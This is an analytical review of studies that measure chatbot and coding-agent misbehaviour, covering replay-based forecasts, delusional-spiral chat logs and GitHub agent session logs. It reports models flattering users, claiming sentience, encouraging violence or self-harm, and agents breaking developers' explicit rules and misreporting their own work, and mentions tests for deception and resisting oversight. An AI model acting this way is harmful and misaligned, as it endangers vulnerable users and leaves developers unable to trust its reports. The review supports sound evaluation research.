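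The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with the mean error of 3.6 for misalignment. An error can't be smaller than 1, so if the six categories averaged at least 37, the mean across all eight would be at least 28. Sheahan and Carroll call the figure a "raw" error, so they may have left out the smoothing or used a different kind of average, letting a few near-zero rates dominate the result. Errors in these categories were also significantly larger on a separate statistical score that allows for small samples, so the difference seems real even if its size is doubtful.

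A simple explanation is that most of the conversations were short, and short conversations rarely lead a model to run programs or work through a long task. About 67% of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The comparison used ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, OpenAI's coding product. WildChat might be an even worse stand-in for Codex.

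Replaying a coding session is also harder than replaying a chat, because each step depends on files and services that may have changed. Letting an untested model act on the real ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in replays of about 120,000 of OpenAI employees' Codex sessions. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a collection of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services.

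To test how realistic the simulation was, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That figure was 11.6% when the simulator had no such help. An outside researcher would need agent session logs that preserve much of the same material.

### The agreement with Petri

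WildChat lets researchers compare different companies' models on the same requests, although nobody outside those companies can check the results against production traffic. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories.

Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. For the 11 models in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. Some points in the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred the models from their release dates.

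Short, everyday chats rank models almost exactly as staged crises do, which is surprising. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. One is that a model's everyday behaviour reflects a general tendency that also governs how it acts when the stakes are high. If so, WildChat could give early warning of serious misbehaviour. The other, which they call more cautious, is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on ordinary faults, such as making things up, following instructions badly or agreeing too readily. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be poor evidence about rare, severe harm.

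The researchers do not know which explanation is right. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's separate scores for deception or resisting oversight might help to decide. If the WildChat ranking predicted only the overall score, the second explanation would be much more plausible. Release dates could also account for part of the agreement, since newer models may do better on both tests. Comparing only models released at about the same time would reduce that effect.

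The judge is an OpenAI model, so it might also rate other OpenAI models too favourably. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking of the 15 models, but o3 is also from OpenAI and could have the same bias. A judge from another company would have been a better check. Even if that judge agreed on which models misbehave most overall, this would not confirm that any particular behaviour, such as opening with praise, is more common in one of them.

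### What the production comparison leaves untested

The same grader labelled the WildChat replays and the production conversations, so its mistakes can cancel out when the two rates are compared. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies on both sides, but the grader catches only 20 of them. Both measured rates are then 20 per 100,000 and the error is 1, the best possible value, even though the true rate is five times as high as the measured one.

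A grader's false alarms can make a bad prediction look good. If the true rates are 2 and 20 per 100,000, the error should be a factor of 10. A grader that finds every case but also flags 0.1% of acceptable replies would report about 102 and 120, which reduces the error to a factor of 1.2. A false-alarm rate that high can't have occurred in the rarest categories, where the measured rates were far below 100 per 100,000, but it is possible in the most common ones. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier work, so the WildChat comparison mainly tests whether old public requests can stand in for new private ones. A researcher with a new codebook still has to validate the labels.

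Sheahan and Carroll also ran the WildChat replays through the safety systems ChatGPT uses. An outsider who sends the prefixes to an API may get replies generated without ChatGPT's system prompt, tools or filters, so the published errors probably understate how much such a replay would differ from real ChatGPT use.

All the production traffic came from OpenAI, and the main dataset excluded business customers, API users, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. WildChat's original conversations were also with OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat would predict the behaviour of other companies' models equally well, which only those companies could test.

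Replay has an advantage over most tests for all of these purposes because models are less likely to recognise it as a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and close to 100% of traditional tests. These replays used recent ChatGPT conversations, though, and a request from 2023 that mentions an old model or event might look more like a test.

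### Later checks

OpenAI has continued to use replay, but it does not seem to have repeated the WildChat comparison for any model after GPT-5.4. Its later work uses private conversations.

OpenAI called the method experimental in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 and warned of sometimes significant biases. It suspected that removing personal information caused one of them, by leading the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none. WildChat's maintainers also removed personal details, so a researcher who replays its conversations should read some flagged replies to check whether a missing name or address caused the label.

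A forecast can be checked later only if the method stays the same. By July, OpenAI had changed its software too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the results after release. The GPT-5.6 card instead reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 gave a median error of 1.2. This is a good sign for the software, but it does not test whether old requests predict new use, because the requests came from the same period and the same model's users.

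OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test that replayed employees' Codex sessions. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the test covered more than 54,000 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. The test compared two replays and did not use a public dataset.

### Replaying an interview finding

A researcher could use replay to test whether current assistants still have the persuasive style that Volpato and colleagues found. The researcher could first, with participants' consent, send the opening messages from the study to the same model through an API and check whether the replies had the style seen in the transcripts. If they did not, the style might come from the product, and replaying thousands of WildChat messages through the same API would be a poor test of the finding.

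If the style did appear, the researcher would next select first messages from WildChat in which different users describe a plan for a personal problem. They would send each message to several current models and to an older model that is still available. Labellers would then apply the "praise before assessment" code without knowing which model wrote each reply.

Suppose an older model praises the plan first in 50 of 1,000 replies and a newer one in 150, with both doing so for 40 of the same messages. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 12. This would be strong evidence that the newer model praises these plans more readily through the API. It would be weaker evidence that ChatGPT's users now get three times as much praise, because replaying WildChat conversations identified the better of two OpenAI models only 63.9% of the time.

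## Delusional conversations as a test of the method on rare, severe harm

Most of the findings so far concern everyday chatbot habits, such as praising a user's plan. The most serious reports concern people who came to believe that a chatbot was conscious, or that it had helped them make a historic discovery, sometimes with great damage to their careers and relationships. A random sample of conversations will contain few such cases, if any. Researchers have therefore asked people who suffered harm for their chat logs.

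### The logs of 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some had answered a survey that the team advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred a few more, whose stories they had investigated. The team left out logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no evidence of delusions.

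In nine of the logs, the user developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and in nine, AI sentience was a main theme. One user started writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Where the model is known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

The team read samples from every log and reduced an initial list of 53 codes to 28, which covered both user and chatbot messages. Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 for each code, with the three previous messages as context. Most codes applied to a message if it scored at least 7. The rest, including those about self-harm and violence, required a score of at least 9.

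To check the labels, three people judged each of 560 messages, 20 for each code. Agreement between Gemini and the human majority was moderate, with a kappa of 0.566. Gemini had flagged half of these messages, and the other half were random. On the random half, kappa was 0.448, and Gemini applied 49 labels while the human majority applied 25. The published rates are therefore probably too high overall, though this varies a lot by code.

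| Code | Published rate | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or affirms the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or conversation grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
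| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The rates are averages across participants, so the heaviest user, who contributed 31% of the messages, doesn't dominate them. The rate for claims of sentience seems fairly reliable, but the rate for grand significance could be several times too high. The check was too small to show by how much.

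Some figures in the paper conflict. The introduction puts sycophancy, which here covers five kinds of affirming or flattering behaviour, at over 80% of chatbot messages, but the chart shows over 70%. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in 17% of cases according to one passage and 33.3% according to the chart. The project page for the later conference version, by Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), gives 70% and 33.3%, so these are probably the intended figures.

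The 33.3% rate is particularly uncertain. Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged as violent and confirmed 82 of 133, but they did not check all the chatbot's replies in the same way. In the validation sample, people confirmed only three of the ten messages that Gemini had flagged as facilitating violence. The rate also depends heavily on a few people, since only two of the 19 participants sent more than four violent messages. There is much stronger evidence that chatbots sometimes encourage violence, because the paper quotes a reply urging revenge on the staff of an AI company.

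Moore and colleagues also confirmed 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts. Within its next three messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

### Romance and long conversations

When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as its average across all the logs to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. That average includes conversations about subjects such as physics or business. As with Shaikh and colleagues' finding that problems follow earlier problems, much of both ratios may reflect differences between conversations.

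Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The regression behind this result compares messages at the same relative position, for example halfway through. At the halfway point, the conversation with more messages left is the longer one. The result therefore shows only that romantic messages occur more often in long conversations. Romance could prolong a conversation, or people could become attached after talking for a long time, and the paper allows for both explanations.

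### What the interviews add

For the companion study *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an experience. Many of the project's interviewees are also in the log study. According to their poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), the researchers recruited from an online community of people with similar experiences and spoke to each participant for 60 to 90 minutes. They had 15 participants by April 2026, but their published findings cover only the first nine.

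Participants often started with practical tasks and moved towards emotional support, role play or intensive work on a large theory. Several came to see the chatbot as alive. Some contacted outsiders about their discoveries or pursued patents, and some lost sleep or money. One described the chatbot as "planting seeds of grandiosity". Participants also described rejecting family members' concerns, which would appear in a chat log only if the user mentioned it.

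Moore and colleagues report that the interviews corroborate the logs. This agreement is good evidence of what happened to these people, because logs don't depend on memory and interviews can cover what happened away from the screen. It doesn't show that the pattern extends to anyone else. People who have discussed their experiences in a support community may also have come to describe them in similar terms, so their similar accounts are weaker evidence than similar accounts from nine strangers would be.

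### What choosing harmed users allows

The log study included only people who had reported harm. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome, and it is often the only practical way to start studying a rare harm. Researchers can use such a sample to establish that a behaviour occurs, show how conversations developed, build a codebook to use elsewhere, and show that existing safeguards failed in particular cases.

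These logs cannot show how common such cases are, or whether the chatbot behaved differently with these people than with others. If chatbots also affirm ordinary users in 65% of messages, the 65% rate in these logs is not evidence that affirmation contributed to the harm, though it might still matter for someone who is vulnerable.

Some of the results also follow partly from how the team chose its logs and codes. Every participant's log contained signs of delusion because the team had excluded logs without them. The team also chose codes partly because they were common in the logs where it then counted them, which makes high rates less surprising. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe these participants and cannot be used to tell delusional conversations from others.

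### The missing comparison

A study that starts with harmed users can still find an association if it adds similar users who came to no harm. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied sentience at least five times. Suppose researchers applied the same code to the logs of 19 comparable people and found the same in 18 of them. Sentience claims would then not distinguish the two groups at all. If they found it in only three, the odds ratio would be:

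$$\frac{18 \times 16}{1 \times 3} = 96$$

With so few people, the 95% interval would run from about 9 to 1,000, but even the low end would be a strong association.

Even if sentience claims were strongly associated with this kind of harm, they would not be a good warning sign by themselves. Suppose one user in 10,000 suffers it, and such claims appear in the logs of 95% of harmed users and 5% of everyone else. Only about one in 530 users with such claims in their logs would have been harmed.

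Deciding who counts as comparable is the hard part. Someone who asks for recipes is a poor match for someone who spends months discussing consciousness. The most informative comparison would be with people who came to no harm but used the same version of ChatGPT in the same months, wrote about the same amount, and discussed similar subjects, such as amateur physics, mysticism or romantic fiction. Researchers would need interviews to establish that these people were unharmed, since someone can be unwell even if their chat log seems calm.

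Matching controls on too many features is also a risk. If sentience claims keep people talking, choosing only controls with equally long conversations would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. They could run the comparison with and without matching on length to see how much this matters. They would also have to check Gemini's labels on the ordinary logs, because Gemini may mistake fiction or banter for sincere claims more often there than in the original logs.

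Researchers can obtain the logs, since ordinary users donated their ChatGPT histories to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. Even a perfect match would not show whether the replies caused the harm, because people who are already becoming unwell may ask for the replies that appear to harm them.

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) did include a comparison group in *AI Psychosis*, but their users were simulated. They collected Reddit posts by 1,166 people who wrote frequently in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and by a much larger group who did not discuss mental health. After matching the groups on writing style, topics and activity, they had a language model imitate individual members in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5, Llama and Qwen. A classifier scored each turn for language resembling the first group's posts. Scores rose over the conversations for simulated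 members of the first group and stayed level or fell for the others.

When the chatbot received the current score and adjusted its replies, the rise was much smaller, so its replies seem to affect the outcome in the simulation. The simulated user is the weak point, because a language model told to write like someone who posts about paranoia may exaggerate the theme as the conversation goes on, whether or not the real person would have. The classifier also learned from the forums people posted in, not from clinical judgements. The study makes it more plausible that chatbots amplify existing beliefs, but it can't replace logs of real unharmed users labelled with the same 28 codes.

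### Why WildChat is a weak control group

WildChat includes ordinary conversations with GPT-4o, but it is a poor comparison for the harmed users' logs. Its conversations average fewer than two turns, while the median conversation in the logs had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. The median participant had exchanged 12,062 messages in total. WildChat's chatbot also had no memory, so users could not build up a relationship with it over months. The standard version's toxicity filter would remove some of the sexual and violent material that matters here.

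A search of WildChat would therefore be more useful if it found claims of sentience than if it didn't. If GPT-4o often claimed to be sentient in its longer conversations about consciousness, this would suggest that such claims are not limited to people who come to harm. If it rarely did, the cause could be WildChat's shorter conversations, lack of memory or plain interface.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how much the interface matters by comparing ChatGPT with the API. A language model played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both interfaces, starting from each of 14 opening messages about conspiracies, possible mania and similar subjects. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply, scoring each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3, and one reply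 could contain several instances. The table shows the average score per reply.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved considerably worse through the API. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the difference in harmful behaviour at 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 9.2. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The effect of the interface can therefore differ a lot between models, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction to API results.

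The GPT-4o gap may exist because ChatGPT passed some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a newer model. OpenAI had announced that this might happen, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API does the same. They used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so the audit does not measure the effects of memory.

The date of the conversations also matters. In API tests from August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same opening messages through the same endpoint in October, it showed more protective than harmful behaviour. A control group from a different month could therefore differ from the harmed users simply because OpenAI had updated the model.

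### Company estimates of possible psychosis

Unlike outsiders, companies can look for these cases among all their users. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI released in 2025. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

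The first estimate counts people whose messages show possible signs of a condition, regardless of how the chatbot replied. It includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, and perhaps some whom the chatbot encouraged to get help. Some people would show signs of psychosis in any week even if chatbots had no effect on mental health. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the estimate does not show how many of these people had delusions associated with AI, and that no outsider has validated the figures.

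Percentages this small are also sensitive to labelling errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. It could also have missed people who described their beliefs calmly. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a reliable yearly one, because many of the same people may appear every week.

The 0.07% can't be compared with the 15.5% of user messages that endorsed a delusion in the log study. The first figure is a share of all users in a week, while the second is a share of messages from 19 people chosen because something had gone wrong. OpenAI could connect the two kinds of evidence by applying the chatbot codes to a sample of the flagged users and to similar users it had not flagged. That would show whether ChatGPT treats the two groups differently, but not whether it made anyone ill.

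Clinical records are another source of evidence. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have played a harmful part in their illness. These records include a professional assessment, which chat logs lack, but they cover only people who reached psychiatric care and whose clinicians noted their chatbot use.

### Replaying the harmful conversations

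OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, so the logs mostly come from a model that ChatGPT no longer offers. To test other models, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users, most of them close to 20 messages long. At each user message, the tested model wrote one reply to the original conversation up to that point, and GPT-5.1 judged the reply against 16 of the chatbot codes.

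In the replay, 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, compared with 86.2% of the replies in the original logs. Sycophancy fell from 62.2% to 35.5%. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, so a change of model can't explain most of the drop.

The main reason is probably how the researchers chose the conversations. For each code, they started with the stretches where the behaviour was most frequent, generally the top 10%, and kept up to 50 that showed it clearly. Suppose every GPT-4o reply had a 50% chance of being delusional. About 5% of ten-reply stretches would contain eight or more delusional replies by chance, and the rate across those stretches would be 82%. Running the same model on them again would give a rate of 50%, an effect called regression to the mean.

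Real conversations differ, so the chosen ones probably also invited worse replies. The four delusional codes averaged about 32% across the complete logs, compared with 50.3% in the replay. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and averaged their results differently.

*DelusionEval* attributes the drop to selection, but also suggests that the replay lacked ChatGPT's system prompt, memory and other context. The audit makes the interface a less obvious explanation, since GPT-4o behaved worse without the interface in that study, but the audit used a different version of GPT-4o and left out memory. Replaying randomly chosen stretches of the same logs would help to separate the explanations, because the gap should mostly disappear if selection is responsible.

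### Longer histories and newer models

Twenty messages is a small part of a conversation that may have run to thousands, so *DelusionEval* also tested GPT-5.4 with more of the earlier messages. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The longer test could use only conversations with that much history, which may differ from the rest, so the paper also includes versions of its context charts with a uniform sample.

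Each extra 100 messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered its rate of discouraging harm by about 4, after allowing for how often the behaviour had already appeared. This adjustment was needed because GPT-5.4 might have been copying the earlier replies, which came from another model and contained much of the same behaviour. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy. These results are the strongest evidence here against using WildChat as a control group, because they show a current type of model behaving differently when the same conversation has a longer history.

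The differences between models are large but don't follow size or release date neatly. The table gives the percentage of replies with each behaviour.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
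| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 9.7 | 14.3 | 69.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on most of these measures, and GPT-5.4 was much better than both. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm, its main weakness, which an overall safety score would obscure. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason longer before answering made no clear difference.

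The selection problem affects every comparison with the original replies, so any model would probably look better than the top row. Comparisons between the tested models are fairer because the models all answered the same messages. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour was 34.7 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, with a 95% interval of 27.7 to 41.6 that allows for repeated conversations from the same person. The drop remained when the researchers left out any one participant. The results in the self-harm and romance columns are less certain because each column is based on conversations from only six people.

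The percentages are not rates for ordinary use, or even for all conversations with vulnerable people. To get closer to a comparison with ordinary use, researchers could replay ordinary conversations on similar subjects and apply the same codes. If GPT-5.4 claimed or implied sentience in 14% of replies to the harmed users' messages but almost never when other people discussed consciousness, researchers could then look for the features of the harmed users' conversations that produced the difference.

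## Coding-assistant conversations and agent logs from GitHub

The WildChat users who misunderstood what a programming chatbot could do typed into a plain text box. Many programmers now use coding agents, which open files, run commands and change a project directly. WildChat contains no such work, and replaying its conversations predicts agents' behaviour poorly. Better public evidence of how agents behave comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store their projects in repositories.

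GitHub also records what happened to a project afterwards. Programmers report bugs and request features in "issues", save changes as "commits", and propose changes for others to review in "pull requests". If a chatbot suggests a fix, a researcher can often check whether the project used it.

### Chats that developers chose to link

In late May 2023, OpenAI began letting people share ChatGPT conversations through links. For *DevGPT*, Xiao, Treude and colleagues (2024) searched for these links nine times between July and October 2023, on GitHub and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. On GitHub, they searched code files, commits, issues, pull requests and discussions. The last collection has 4,733 links and 29,778 prompts with ChatGPT's answers. More than half of the links, and over three-quarters of the prompts, came from code files.

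For each link, the dataset records the page that mentioned it, who posted it and the surrounding text. In one example, Xiao and colleagues show a conversation beside the related pull request and the code change the developer then made. WildChat has no comparable record of what users do with a program after its chatbot writes it.

Developers posted only the conversations they thought worth sharing. In *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,547 links to conversations from GitHub up to June 2024, and describe them as conversations that developers found valuable enough to refer to or reuse. Unhelpful conversations are much less likely to appear. Few of the conversations concerned software design. This may be because developers seldom asked ChatGPT about design, or because those conversations gave them less to cite in a commit.

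Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?*, expanded DevGPT's set of 413 conversations from GitHub issues to 876 by searching all GitHub issues up to April 2024. They excluded 190 that were unrelated to solving the issue, such as complaints about a broken link, and judged whether each of the remaining 686 had helped.

A conversation counted as helpful if other developers praised it, reacted with an approving emoji, used it for ideas or put its suggestion into the project. ChatGPT supplied code in 103 conversations that showed none of these signs. For 87 of them, Ehsani and colleagues could use software to search the project's later commits for similar code, and they found a match in only two.

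Of the 686 conversations, 428 (62%) counted as helpful. In 121 of the other 258, the issue was unresolved and nobody had pointed out a particular fault in ChatGPT's answer, so not all 258 are failures. If all 121 had helped someone, the share would be 80%. A commit containing ChatGPT's code is good evidence that the developer used it, but a comment that some links "may be useful" was also enough for a conversation to count as helpful. This generous rule probably explains why 31 of 33 conversations about system design counted as helpful, since most of them were brainstorming.

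### Testing a pattern from benchmarks

Researchers can also use DevGPT to test a finding from other data. In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) read 3,566 prompts from nine benchmarks, or sets of test problems, for models that write code. They found that 82% had at least one fault, such as a spelling mistake or an unclear description. To see whether real prompts have similar faults, they then read the 371 DevGPT conversations in which ChatGPT wrote Python or Java code at a developer's request. Of these, 198 (53%) had a fault.

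Real prompts therefore seem cleaner, but the individual faults suggest otherwise.

| Fault | Benchmark prompts | Developers' conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or grammar | 8.5% | 14.3% |
| Unclear description | 3.5% | 15.4% |
| Link or reference the model may be unable to use | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Function name does not match its purpose | 37.0% | Not among the reported faults |
| Missing context | Not among the reported faults | 13.7% |

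These percentages are the published counts divided by the totals. The faults in the first three rows are more common in developers' conversations than in the benchmarks. The benchmarks have a higher overall rate mainly because of faults in naming and formatting. Over half of the benchmark prompts had a badly formatted documentation comment (a standard note that explains what a piece of code does), and few people would write such a comment in a chat.

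The higher rates in the first three rows are not quite fair to the developers either, because a conversation can contain several prompts, which gives it more chances to have a fault. Siddiq and colleagues also describe the unclear conversations as ones where ChatGPT misunderstood and gave the wrong output, so some of them may be ChatGPT's mistakes. The two labellers agreed less on the conversations (kappa 0.60) than on the benchmarks (0.76). The study is good evidence that some benchmark faults also occur in real use and that benchmarks leave out a common one, missing context, but it is weak evidence about which set of prompts is better overall.

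### From shared chats to agent session logs

Most of what a coding agent does happens between messages, so a shared chat is a poor record of its work. An agent session log records, in order, the prompts, messages and tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or running a command). Several collections of these logs appeared in 2026.

SpecStory is a program that saves developers' conversations with coding agents as text files. Some developers upload these files to GitHub with their projects. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,789 such sessions in 1,441 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The files do not record which model the agent used, and about 9,100 do not identify the agent.

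For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected sessions from developers who had installed Entire, a tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits. By September 2026, the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Entire estimates which lines of a commit the agent wrote and which the developer did. Baumann and colleagues also replayed the agents' edits and compared them with the commits, and found that 59% of the code the agents produced ended up in the commits.

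That figure was 44% in the first release, in April. Between the releases, the number of repositories more than tripled and the share of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 69%, so the change may reflect the different sample as well as any improvement in agents. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, where developers presumably know the tool unusually well.

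SWE-chat also omits sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent did, because Entire publishes a log only when there is a commit. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success rating of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the overall average would be 59.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by collecting logs that GitHub itself publishes. GitHub can run agents on its own computers, and anyone can open the "Agents" tab of a public repository to read what the agents did there. The dataset contains 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories, dated May 2025 to September 2026. It includes sessions that ended in an error and sessions whose changes the project never accepted.

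These totals slightly overstate how much larger AgentLogs is than SWE-chat. A session in SWE-chat is a whole conversation, while a session in AgentLogs is one run of the agent, so a developer who asks for a correction starts a new session. The closest equivalent to a SWE-chat session is what AgentLogs calls a task. AgentLogs has 363,624 tasks, about 20 times the number of sessions in SWE-chat.

GitHub's Copilot agent was used in 98.8% of the runs, so AgentLogs is not much use for comparing agents. The model's name is missing for 25.3% of sessions. Like WildChat, the data contain bursts that could be mistaken for a change in behaviour. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions came from requests to review code, which are rare at other times. Richards and colleagues think GitHub briefly recorded such requests as agent sessions.

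AgentLogs includes GitHub usernames, which identify repeat users much more reliably than WildChat's hashed IP addresses. The usernames can also reveal who the developers are, and none of them opted in to the dataset. Richards and colleagues point out that GitHub's rules allow people to collect public data, but even developers who knew their prompts were public may not have expected them to appear in a research dataset. The earlier cautions about quoting WildChat therefore apply here too.

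AIDev, by contrast, contains the results of agents' work without the steps that led to them. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) reports that the dataset covers 932,791 pull requests that agents opened in 116,211 repositories. A researcher can see each proposed change, the reviews and whether the project accepted it, but not whether the agent tested the code first.

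| Dataset | Whose work it contains | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevGPT | People who posted ChatGPT links on GitHub or Hacker News in 2023 | Chats and the pages that link to them | Chats nobody shared, and work outside the chat |
| SpecStory files | Developers who uploaded their saved sessions | Prompts, replies and tool calls | The model, often the agent, and sessions nobody uploaded |
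| SWE-chat | Developers who installed Entire and published their logs | Prompts, replies, tool calls, commits and who wrote each line | Abandoned work, private projects and whether a project accepted a pull request |
| AgentLogs | Users of GitHub's own agent service in public repositories with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks) | Prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and their results, and linked pull requests | Agents on developers' own computers, private projects and separate commit records |
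| AIDev | Public projects in which agents opened pull requests | Commits, changed files, reviews and whether the project accepted the change | Prompts, tool calls and work that never became a pull request |

### When developers object to what an agent did

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* is the largest study of how agents go wrong in these logs. Tang and colleagues combined their SpecStory sessions with 5,785 from SWE-chat's first release, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They searched for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. The agent may have ignored an instruction, or followed it literally and missed what the developer meant. They do not count mistakes that the developer overlooked or fixed without comment.

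GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and listed possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each claim and rejected 13,778 of the 29,896 episodes. In some of the rejected episodes, it had criticised behaviour the developer never objected to, and in others it had relied on something the log could not show. The most common error, in 36% of the rejected episodes, was claiming that the agent had not done something that could have happened outside the recorded chat.

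That left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be real. They also read 30 full sessions to see what GPT-5.4 had missed, and rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the procedure on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340. The similar counts make it less likely that the total reflects a quirk of one company's model.

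Two researchers developed the categories by reading 100 episodes, then revised them twice after checking samples of GPT-5.4's provisional labels. An episode can belong to more than one category. The table shows the share of episodes in each category, separately for agents that work inside a code editor, such as Cursor, and agents that developers control from a terminal, such as Claude Code.

| What went wrong | All | Editor | Terminal |
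|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule from the developer | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
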